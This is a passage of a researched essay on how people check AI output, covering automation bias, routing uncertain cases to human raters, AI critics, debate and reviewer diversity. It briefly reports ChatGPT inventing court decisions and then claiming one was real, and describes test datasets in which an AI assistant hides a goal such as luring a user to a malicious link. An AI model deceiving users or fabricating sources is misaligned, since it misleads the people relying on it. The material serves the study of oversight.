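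Having enough time mainly helps people find the right answer. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people followed wrong advice about as often with a 30-second limit (72%) as without one (75%). But with the limit, they replaced wrong advice with the right answer only 6% of the time, about 12 points less often than without it. Part of that drop may come from people who ran out of time, since Shaw and Nave counted those cases as wrong.

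Warnings attached to the advice can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial with 72 physicians in which showing accuracy ratings beside ChatGPT's recommendations raised diagnostic scores by 7.6 points.

An easy way to check may matter more than any of these, because it can make up for a lack of expertise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify. An invented source should be among the easiest errors to catch, since anyone can look it up, but someone has to look. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief in a suit against the airline Avianca that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer yes. Avianca's lawyers searched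 for the decisions and couldn't find them.

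## When people and AI together verify better than AI alone

A reviewer who misses most of an AI's errors and rejects some of its right answers can make the final answers less accurate than the AI's own. In experiments, adding people usually hasn't helped. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a correction for small samples.

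People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. That shortfall was 0.27 on tasks with a fixed set of options, which most resemble checking an answer.

When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but it fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better than people. In more than 95% of cases, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

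They illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which is worse than the AI alone. With bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help, which is better than either alone. There was probably room for a gain on both tasks, because if people's mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The people judging reviews apparently couldn't tell when to believe the AI and when to believe themselves.

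Newer AI hasn't changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. The shortfall is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. Without that measurement, an experiment can show that AI helps people but not whether people improve on the AI's results.

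*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) cites an exception to the average, a study by Woelfle and colleagues in which people and AI together appraised medical evidence with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either alone. The result can also depend on what is measured. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts who used AI to mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings typically identified individual awakenings no better than the AI did alone. But when they used the AI as a quality check, they often counted awakenings more accurately than it did, and the count is what matters clinically. A count can be right even if some individual events are wrong, because a missed awakening and a false one cancel out.

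### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues looked for the sentences on which the AI was weak and gave only those to people.

The test set had 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was treated as correct. The AI checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict of accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted runs, which left about 33. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

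The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people, recruited online and not chosen for skill at fact checking, were individually right 75.1% of the time. Their majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, still well below the AI.

But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority of people were right 71.3% of the time. Let *s* be the share of sentences that go to people, *h* people's accuracy on those sentences and *a* the AI's accuracy on the same ones. Overall accuracy is then

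$$\text{accuracy with routing} = \text{AI accuracy} + s\,(h - a)$$

With the study's numbers, the gain is

$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) = 0.146 \times 10.8 \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

which takes accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. In sentences, the AI got about 169 of the 280 right and people got about 200.

The formula shows that a gain requires some signal of where the AI is likely to be wrong, and that people must do better than the AI on the cases the signal picks out. Poor AI performance on those cases isn't enough, because people may find them just as hard. People don't have to be better overall, which is how this scheme avoids the usual result for teams with a stronger AI.

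When people could see the evidence the AI had found, their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. The gain was then 0.146 × 24.0, or about 3.5 points, and the team reports an overall accuracy of 91.3%. Both results may be slightly too high, because the team chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which it measured the gain. In the experiment with evidence, people from earlier rounds could also take part again, so practice may explain some of their success.

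Having several people judge each sentence improved accuracy at least as much as the evidence did. Individual raters in that experiment were right 75.1% of the time, so the majority vote added about 9 points. In an earlier comparison of individual raters, the evidence had added 6 points.

Routing left the AI's confident errors uncorrected. By these figures, the AI got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong, but only about 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences that people reviewed. Even with flawless reviewers, the other 125 or so errors would have limited accuracy to about 93.5%. Sending people more sentences did not solve this. Once the cutoff rose past about 74% confidence, routing no longer beat the AI alone, because people's verdicts replaced too many of the AI's correct ones.

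### What to show the people who check

The AI checker produced search results, selected quotations, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of showing some or all of this to raters, plus a group with no help, and gave each version to different people. These are the results for individual raters on the 280 doubtful sentences:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy overall |
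|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposing arguments | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. Evidence alone was the only form of help that clearly improved overall accuracy, as it helped when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong.

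Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people much more accurate when the AI was right but much less accurate when it was wrong, which canceled most of the benefit. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also misled people. A verdict alone lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong too, but that drop could be due to chance.

Showing raters the evidence may help because they can use it even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. If the AI finds the right web page but misreads a date, a rater who sees only the page can still read the date correctly, but a rater who also sees the AI's explanation has to notice that it uses the wrong date.

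Routing also changes which kind of help is best, because it selects the sentences on which the AI's verdict is least reliable. Compared with no help, evidence added 8 points when the AI was right and 2.5 when it was wrong. The fuller version added about 15 points when the AI was right and subtracted about 16 when it was wrong. If those effects were the same everywhere, the fuller version would be better wherever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. A company that tested both on ordinary sentences could therefore choose the one that does worse on the doubtful sentences its reviewers get.

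In the version with opposing arguments, one AI output argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Raters didn't over-rely on either, but they didn't learn anything from them either. This was a weak test of debate. The team hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and raters had twice as much text to read as in the next longest version, so many may have skipped it. (Debates shown to judges with opposed beliefs are a separate matter, which belongs with the evidence on differing viewpoints.)

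### Practice and pay

In a later round with the same pool of raters, the accuracy of individuals working without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice, although weaker raters may also have been less likely to return. Routing still worked and gave 90.3% accuracy with unassisted raters. But showing raters the evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were with no help.

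Presumably the practiced raters could find good evidence themselves, so the AI could add only its conclusion, which was wrong on about two in five of these sentences. Most experiments on AI assistance use newcomers for an hour or two, so their results may not apply well to people who check AI output every day. An organization that adopts a form of AI assistance because it worked in a trial would need to test it again after a few months.

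Offering raters a bonus for accuracy made little difference. Some could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Without help, they were right 68.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for raters with no bonus. With evidence, they did slightly worse than raters with no bonus. Neither difference was significant. Shaw and Nave's combination of pay and immediate feedback had a much larger effect on puzzle solvers, which is another hint that most of that effect came from the feedback.

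### Eight kinds of question and almost no gain

Rishub Jain also directed a broader test, with a much less encouraging result. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues collected 1,886 questions from nine datasets, covering factual lookups, graduate-level science, reasoning puzzles, long stories and deception by AI systems. They left one dataset out of the routing test because the AI, GPT-5-mini, got 98.3% of it right. On the 952 questions used to measure results, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time.

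The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four of the 952 questions. The study had almost no chance of distinguishing an effect that small from zero.

People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached nearly 78% accuracy. The actual rules achieved less than a twentieth of the possible improvement.

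The questions on which the AI was least confident show what went wrong. In the Xu study, these were the tenth of each dataset with the lowest confidence, or the lowest fifth for the reasoning puzzles.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful cases as a share of the total | 14.6% | 12.8% |
| AI accuracy on them | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Accuracy of the majority of people on them | 71.3% | 35.2% |
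| Effect of sending all of them to people | +1.6 points | −0.3 points |

In both studies, the AI tended to get questions wrong when confidence was low. But in the broader test, people tended to get those questions wrong too. The raters were again members of the public, and someone who can look up whether algae turn lakes green may have no idea how to identify a molecule from its spectrum. Experts might have done much better on the science questions.

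The task probably matters most. One of the eight datasets, FACTS Search, asks factual questions that people can research online, much as the raters did in the earlier study. On this dataset, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain that Jain and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, since the gain is only three questions out of 180, but both gains came from people being more accurate than the AI on doubtful questions. FACTS Search had 20 of these, and people got 45% right, compared with 30% for the AI.

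The confidence signal failed differently on the three deception datasets, where people and the AI judged whether an AI assistant's behavior in a conversation was suspicious. The assistant might be pursuing a hidden goal, such as getting a user to click a suspicious link. On these datasets, people and the AI did make different mistakes. In one dataset, people caught attempts at social manipulation, such as coaxing out a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats. But the AUROC of the AI's confidence was about 0.50, no better than chance, so confidence couldn't be used to pick out the conversations that needed human review.

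On a sample of 191 questions from all eight datasets, the AUROC was about 0.81, which seems high enough for routing. But the AI was far more accurate on some datasets than on others, so much of that AUROC may come from differences between datasets, as in the earlier example of history and arithmetic.

Xu and colleagues suggest looking for signals other than confidence. In FACTS Search, for example, all 12 questions that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only one lookup, while the AI did better on questions that chained several facts together. A system could use the number of steps to decide whether to send a question to people or the AI, but a pattern that researchers found by reading 12 questions might not hold for others.

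Two forms of help also gave mixed results on the doubtful questions. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised their individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. About two thirds of the extra right answers came on questions the AI had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, 61% of people's answers still followed one of its suggestions. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but people's accuracy on those questions was 5 points higher than when they worked alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people may have followed a wrong suggestion on questions they would have got wrong anyway.

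The other approach split each question into smaller tasks and gave people only the ones on which the AI was unsure. Dividing the work was associated with better results in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2026. Here it helped with questions made up of separate lookups. It failed on all 17 deception questions on which the AI was unsure, because the AI wrote tasks about the subject of the conversation and left out whether the assistant had a hidden motive. For example, it turned a conversation in which an AI tutor tried to get someone to click a malicious link into ten tasks about gardening.

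As models get stronger, there will probably be fewer questions on which a member of the public does better than the AI. People will still need to do some checks however good the AI gets, because they have information it lacks, as Kara Swisher did about her own words.

### Too much trust or too little

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people in its experiments gave the AI too little weight, and that the best policy was to tell them the AI's exact assessment. This is nearly the opposite of what concern about over-reliance suggests, which is to hide the AI's opinion from reviewers.

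About 1,500 people in the first experiment judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to be well calibrated. They could search the web, earned 35 cents for each right answer and learned the truth after every statement.

If the AI gives a probability *x* that a statement is true, a person who simply follows it will be right with a probability of

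$$\max(x,\; 1-x)$$

People were more accurate than the AI only when it was unsure, with a probability between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they were less accurate. When the AI's probability was 57%, people were right about 64% of the time, while following the AI gives 57% accuracy. At 81%, following the AI gives 81% accuracy, and people reached about 79%. At 24%, following it gives 76%, and people reached about 73%.

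Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people ignored good advice from the AI almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own information, rather than because they distrusted the AI. In their model, correcting the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the distrust would raise it by only 0.1. The raw answers also suggest overconfidence, since 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true. The estimated split between the two causes depends on assumptions about how people combine information. An earlier study that two of the three researchers worked on found instead that radiologists judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight.

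Full disclosure is best here because the accuracy curve bends upward, lowest in the middle and rising at both ends. Whenever the curve bends this way, vaguer information makes people less accurate. Suppose half of the statements have an AI probability of 24% and half have 81%. People who see the exact figure for each statement are right about 76% of the time on average. If they saw only the average, about 52%, they would be right about 63% of the time.

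A second experiment tested the policies directly:

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, every statement | Nothing from the AI | 68.9% |
| People, every statement | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI, every statement | – | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the average for the cases they get | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

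Disclosure adds more than 3 points when people decide every case, but only 0.2 points, which could be chance, when the AI decides the cases it is confident about. The advantage over the AI alone is about 1.5 points, close to what Jain and colleagues got from unassisted raters, and almost all of it comes from routing. Routing also cut the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20.

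The disagreement with the over-reliance results is smaller than it looks, because over-reliance and under-response are measured against different baselines. Measures of over-reliance compare people with how they would have done alone, on the cases where the AI is wrong. Measures of under-response compare them with someone who gives the AI the weight it deserves, across all cases. The same person can therefore both over-rely and under-respond. The reviewer in the earlier example of 1,000 answers accepted most of the wrong ones but would still have done better by accepting every answer. The raters in the DeepMind study also got at least 14% of the doubtful sentences wrong when the AI had them right, whatever help they saw.

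The studies also differed in what they showed people. Agarwal and colleagues showed only a number, and frequent feedback let people learn how reliable it was. The DeepMind raters made the most errors when a verdict came with reasons. A paragraph with citations can persuade someone to abandon a correct answer, whereas a probability of 81% gives them no argument to be persuaded by.

So the case for full disclosure is strong when a person must decide every case and the AI gives calibrated numbers without arguments, as might happen where a law or professional rule requires a human decision. For doubtful cases that have already gone to people, neither study found much benefit in showing the AI's opinion. The DeepMind results favor showing its evidence instead, because raters who saw the evidence did better on the doubtful sentences than raters who saw only a verdict and a fairly well-calibrated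 confidence score. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test whether showing evidence helps.

### AI critics

An AI critic flags possible flaws in an answer and leaves the judgment to a person. This could help especially with confident errors, since a reviewer who sees nothing wrong with a fluent answer has little reason to look closer. For example, if the critic flags a citation as not supporting a claim, the reviewer can check that citation.

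OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early AI critic from 2024, looked for bugs in computer code. According to Jain and colleagues, it did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. That is the usual result when the AI is the stronger partner. AI critics that list more real flaws also tend to list more nonexistent ones, and the reviewer has to sort them out. This matters less when each criticism is quick to check, as with a citation, than when checking it means redoing the work.

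More recent critics have taken on harder material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists examine reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, some by people and some by AI. Two reviewers can object to the same part of a paper for different reasons. One might say that an experiment had too few patients and the other that the patients were too young. The comparison therefore counted both kinds of overlap:

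| Share of one human reviewer's points that a second reviewer also raised | Second reviewer is human | Second reviewer is AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same part of the paper | 43.8% | 64.2% |
| Same criticism | 25.8% | 27.1% |

The AI was much better than another person at picking out the parts of a paper that a human reviewer would question, but barely better at raising the same objection. This suggests using an AI critic mainly to show people where to look. That fits the DeepMind results, in which people did best when the AI pointed them to material without giving its conclusion.

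AI reviewers also overlapped with one another much more than people did, so a second and third AI reviewer would add less than a second and third person. All of these figures measure agreement with other reviewers, not correctness. A criticism that only the AI raised could be invented, or it could point to a real error that every human reviewer missed, like the errors in the physicists' own solutions that GPT-6 Astra's answers exposed.

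## What differences of viewpoint add to a group of reviewers

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors the first one misses. People with opposed views may be good at this if they overlook different errors.

### Two groups that each miss 30%

Suppose two groups each miss 30% of false statements, and a statement passes only if both approve it. If their misses are independent, meaning each group is equally likely to miss a false statement whether or not the other misses it, 9% of false statements pass (0.3 × 0.3). If both groups miss exactly the same statements, 30% pass, the same as with one group.

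Requiring agreement also blocks true statements. If each group wrongly objects to 20% of them, independently, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% pass.

Real groups will usually fall somewhere between independent and identical. If ρ is the correlation between the two groups' mistakes, the shares that pass are

$$\text{false: } 0.09 + 0.21\rho \qquad\qquad \text{true: } 0.64 + 0.16\rho$$

For 1,000 statements, 900 of them true and 100 false, this gives:

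| Who has to approve | False statements passed | True statements passed | Share of passed statements that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 30 | 720 | 4.0% |
| Both, mistakes independent | 9 | 576 | 1.5% |
| Both, correlation of 0.5 | about 20 | 648 | 2.9% |
| Both, mistakes identical | 30 | 720 | 4.0% |

If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the second group blocks 21 more false statements but also 144 more true ones, or about seven for each false one. That could be worthwhile for medical advice but not for restaurant tips.

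Two politically opposed groups can together catch more false statements than two groups whose errors are independent. Suppose half of the false statements favor one side and half favor the other, and each group misses 50% of those that favor its own side but only 10% of those that favor its opponents. Each group misses 30% overall, but only 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of false statements get past both, compared with 9% if their errors were independent.

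Larger numbers don't make up for shared errors. When *n* reviewers' ratings are averaged and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average is as accurate as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are still worth slightly less than two. This is the reason to look for raters who usually disagree, as X's bridging algorithm does, instead of just more raters.

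### A balanced crowd against fact checkers

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested whether politically balanced groups of ordinary people could do the work of professional fact checkers. Facebook supplied the articles, which its software had selected partly because they seemed likely to be false or misleading. Three fact checkers researched 207 of them. A group of 1,128 Americans, recruited online, each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines, spending about 36 seconds per article.

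The three fact checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. When readers could also see the publisher's name, the average rating of eight readers had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact checkers' average rating. With 22 readers, the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than the average correlation among the fact checkers.

This comparison flatters the crowd, because an average of three fact checkers is less noisy than any one of them and so is easier to agree with. A fourth fact checker who had a correlation of 0.62 with each of the others would have one of about 0.72 with their average:

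$$\frac{0.62}{\sqrt{(1+2\times 0.62)/3}} \approx 0.72$$

By that standard, 22 readers nearly matched a professional, which is impressive given that they hadn't opened the article.

The crowd did worse on articles the fact checkers disagreed on. Its ratings separated true articles from the rest with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.92 when all three fact checkers agreed, but only 0.74 to 0.78 when they didn't. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since the right answer is doubtful when experts disagree.

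The political balance apparently contributed little. Democrats agreed with the fact checkers more than Republicans did, and people who knew more about politics agreed with them more than people who knew less. Yet 26 Democrats, or 26 people with above-average political knowledge, did not do detectably better than a balanced crowd of 26. The main benefit of using the better raters was that the crowd could be about half the size. Balance therefore did little to reduce accuracy, but the experiment provides no evidence that it improved accuracy either. For Allen and colleagues, the main advantage of a balanced crowd is that it is harder to accuse of liberal bias.

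### Whether diversity can beat ability

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed that a diverse group can outperform a group of the most able individuals. In their simulation, problem solvers, each with its own rule for how far to jump, looked for the highest number on a ring of random numbers. When one got stuck, the next carried on from there. The best individual solvers tended to use similar rules and got stuck in the same places, so a randomly chosen group usually reached a higher number than a group of the best. The best solvers correspond to the group in the earlier example whose members missed the same things.

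The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem behind the claim was close to trivial. Under its assumptions, the "best" group consists of copies of one solver, while the random group is large enough to include every solver it needs. Thompson also thought that randomness, not diversity, explained the simulation's results. In 2019, Patrick Grim and colleagues showed that the result depends on how random the numbers are. When the numbers follow more of a pattern, skill on one problem carries over to the next, and groups chosen for ability can do better.

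In the simulation, every solver can see that 95 is higher than 90, but a reviewer who finds an error may fail to convince the others. Requiring both sides to approve a statement avoids this problem, because either side can block it without persuading anyone. However, this also allows a mistaken side to block a correct statement.

In Allen's data, groups that mixed intuitive and analytical thinkers did no better than groups of analytical thinkers, and if anything did slightly worse, but this doesn't settle the dispute.

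### Partisans who compare their answers

People can sometimes correct a shared bias without hearing from opponents. In *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019), Republicans and Democrats exchanged estimates on politically charged factual questions only with members of their own party. Groups from both parties became more accurate, and the two parties' answers moved closer together. In George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, Becker cautions that the participants were motivated to be accurate, unlike people stirring up controversy.

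Exchanging estimates helps when the people who are furthest off are also the most willing to change their guesses. Suppose the true figure is 10, and three people of the same party guess 10, 12 and 20, for an average of 14. If the person who guessed 20 is unsure and moves to the average, the new average is 12. But if that person is confident and the other two move to 14 instead, the average rises to 16.

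Confident errors can therefore spread through a group. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports laboratory experiments in which people answered questions over several anonymous rounds. The group's final accuracy depended strongly on how "tricky" a question was. A tricky question is one that people are likely to answer confidently but wrongly, which is different from a difficult one. Most of the learning came from people who were willing to say they were undecided. This is worrying because people with a chatbot in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments rarely admitted that they didn't know.

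Exchanging answers also makes a group's members less independent. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, with more than 500,000 responses from nearly 2,000 people, found that seeing others' answers sometimes led to herding and made the crowd less accurate. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. They report that the effect of exchanging answers depends on both the initial estimates and how much a few people dominate the network. They think earlier results conflicted because researchers looked only at the network.

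The clearest case for mixing viewpoints comes from *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2018), a study that showed 1,200 conservatives and 1,200 liberals a graph of Arctic sea ice and asked how much ice there would be in 2025. NASA projected a decline. At first, 60.6% of conservatives and 74.1% of liberals predicted a decline, counting some additional trials. Some participants then saw the average answer of four other people, without party labels, and could revise their own answer twice.

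In mixed networks, 88.3% of conservatives ended up with the right direction, compared with 71.3% in all-conservative networks. Liberals did about equally well in both kinds of network. Everyone saw the same graph, so the conservatives' extra errors probably came from how they read it rather than from missing information. But there were only five all-conservative networks, and the researchers call this comparison preliminary.

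### Teams that write together

Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, looked for the same effect on Wikipedia. They scored each editor from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on how much text the editor had added to articles about American liberalism and conservatism. The score is only a rough guide to an editor's politics, since it correlated at 0.35 with reported party among the 28 surveyed editors in the comparison.

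A team's polarization was the variance of its members' scores, which is 0 if all the scores are the same and 1 if half are at each extreme. A program rated each article on Wikipedia's six-level quality scale. An increase in the variance from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a higher quality level by about 19 for political articles, and by about 2 for articles on social issues or science.

The factor of 19 applies to an increase of 1 in variance, which means going from a uniform team to one split evenly between the extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the published figure is right, a difference of that size multiplies the odds by 18.57^0.04, or about 1.12. The study is also correlational. Shi and colleagues controlled for an article's length, its numbers of edits and editors, and the editors' experience, but well-run articles may attract a wider range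 of editors for other reasons.

Polarized teams argued more on articles' discussion pages, covered a narrower range of subjects, and more often cited Wikipedia's policies, which include neutrality and citing sources. These policies may matter as much as the mix of people, because they let an editor who objects to a sentence demand evidence for it.

A controlled experiment on note writing found a less consistent benefit. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026), 432 people wrote notes about misleading political posts, first alone and then in pairs that discussed the post by chat. Three PhD students from outside the United States served as the experts and rated the notes' helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average was 2.9 for notes written alone and 3.4 for notes written together.

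Mixed pairs had an advantage only on posts from Republican accounts, where their notes improved by 0.78 points, compared with 0.11 for pairs of Republicans. Pairs of Democrats did no better on those posts than pairs of Republicans, so having authors who opposed the post wasn't enough to produce the gain. On Democratic posts, the makeup of the pair made no clear difference. The result for Republican posts is based on 72 pairs, was one of several comparisons, and only just reached statistical significance.

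Showing people each other's politics had a clearer effect. Half the conditions used chat names such as "Democrat 1" and "Republican 2", and the others used "Participant 1" and "Participant 2". Notes improved by 0.76 points with the neutral names and by only 0.16 with the party names. Ordinary raters from both parties saw the same pattern. Everyone wrote alone first, so extra time to think could explain some of the overall improvement, but not the difference between neutral and party names.

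The party label also hurt pairs from the same party, so hostility between opponents can't fully explain the harm. In *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019), people thought others who shared their politics were better at an unrelated task, and turned to them for help even when someone else was more accurate. A person who knows a partner's party may weigh the label instead of the argument. Juncosa and colleagues suggest matching people with different views while keeping their affiliations hidden.

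Their experiment measured how helpful the notes seemed, not whether they were accurate. Shi's quality scale doesn't directly measure accuracy either. A clear, well-sourced note can score highly on both measures and still contain a mistake.

### AI debate for judges with opposed beliefs

A single reviewer can also hear opposing views from AI. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They answered, consulted GPT-4o for three rounds, and answered again.

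In the debates, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. In the other condition, a single AI adviser argued for one side, chosen at random. The debaters and the adviser could cite reference material, and the judges could ask questions.

| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
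| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate did 10 points better than the single adviser overall. The advantage was 15 points for mainstream judges and less than 5 for skeptics, and the skeptics' difference could be due to chance. Judges' confidence was also more accurate with debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 for the single adviser (lower is better). Both scores are poor, since stating 50% every time would score 0.25.

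The single adviser was a weak opponent for debate, because it argued for the wrong side about half the time. When it contradicted judges who had started out right, about half of them switched to the wrong answer. The published counts imply that judges were right in about 84% of the sessions where the adviser was right and in 37% of those where it was wrong. If judges would react the same way to an adviser with an accuracy of *p*, their own accuracy would be

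$$37\% + 47\% \times p$$

This exceeds debate's 70% accuracy once the adviser is right about 70% of the time. A good chatbot is usually more accurate than that, so debate is most useful when nobody knows how much to trust the AI on a question.

Debate helped the judges more than a pair of opposing arguments helped the fact-checking raters in Jain and colleagues' study. This may be because the debate had three rounds with questions and took about 11 minutes per task.

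Rahman and colleagues tested judges one at a time, so their experiment can't show how a mixed panel would have performed. Working that out would require knowing how often a mainstream judge and a skeptic got the same claim wrong. Only AI judges assessed the climate claims in the study.

### Whether several AI models can stand in for people

In the same study, GPT-4o also judged the debated claims after being told to act as a person with the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human participants. It judged 78.5% of the claims correctly with these personas and 69.8% without them. The human participants judged 70.1% correctly.

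The personas didn't reproduce the people well, which limits their use as an easy way to get a mixed panel. After a debate, the AI agreed with the matching person 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. The persona made GPT-4o more accurate but not more like the person. All the personas also run on the same underlying model, so changing the persona can't supply a fact the model never learned.

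Using models from different companies should help more, though less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time. A system that looks for disagreement between two such models, like the MIT method described earlier, would miss 60% of the questions that both get wrong.

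Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors across companies. Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also found that AI judges favor models similar to themselves, so a judge may be most lenient towards the errors it would make itself.

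Several models can still catch mistakes that only one of them makes. But on present evidence they are a poor substitute for people with opposing viewpoints, because the best models make the most similar mistakes. Li and colleagues likewise warn that AI tools given to raters may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the note.

### Errors that one side wants to find

These results suggest that mixing viewpoints helps reviewers find errors that one side is motivated to notice, but helps little with errors that no reviewer has the knowledge or time to check. This is an inference, because none of the experiments compared the two kinds of error directly.

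The sea-ice graph fits it best, because everyone had the information they needed, one side tended to misread the graph, and seeing the other side's answers helped. On Wikipedia, political variety among editors was also much more strongly associated with quality in political articles than in scientific ones.

Rahman's COVID-19 claims look more like the other kind. Before any help, mainstream judges and skeptics were about equally accurate, in the low 60s in percentage terms, so a judge's beliefs about the pandemic did little to predict whether they would know a detail about masks. Both groups improved by 7 points when the AI debaters supplied arguments and sources. Community Notes also gets much of its knowledge from outside its mixed group of contributors, because its notes frequently rely on professional fact checkers, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*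 (2025).

Some of the evidence fits less well. Becker's partisans improved without any opponents, and two Democrats wrote no better notes on Republican posts than two Republicans did. A motive to doubt a claim may be enough to make someone suspicious of it, but they still have to find out what is wrong with it.

Suppose the two groups from the start of this section each still miss 30 of 100 false statements, but 20 of those concern things that nobody in either group can check, such as the correct dose of a rare drug. Each group also misses 10 of the other 80, independently of the other group. Both groups then approve all 20 uncheckable statements and about one of the others, so about 21 get through instead of the 9 expected if all their misses were independent. A third group with another political outlook could stop at most the one checkable statement, while a pharmacist might stop most of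 the 20.

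## How raters with opposing views judge AI-written notes on X

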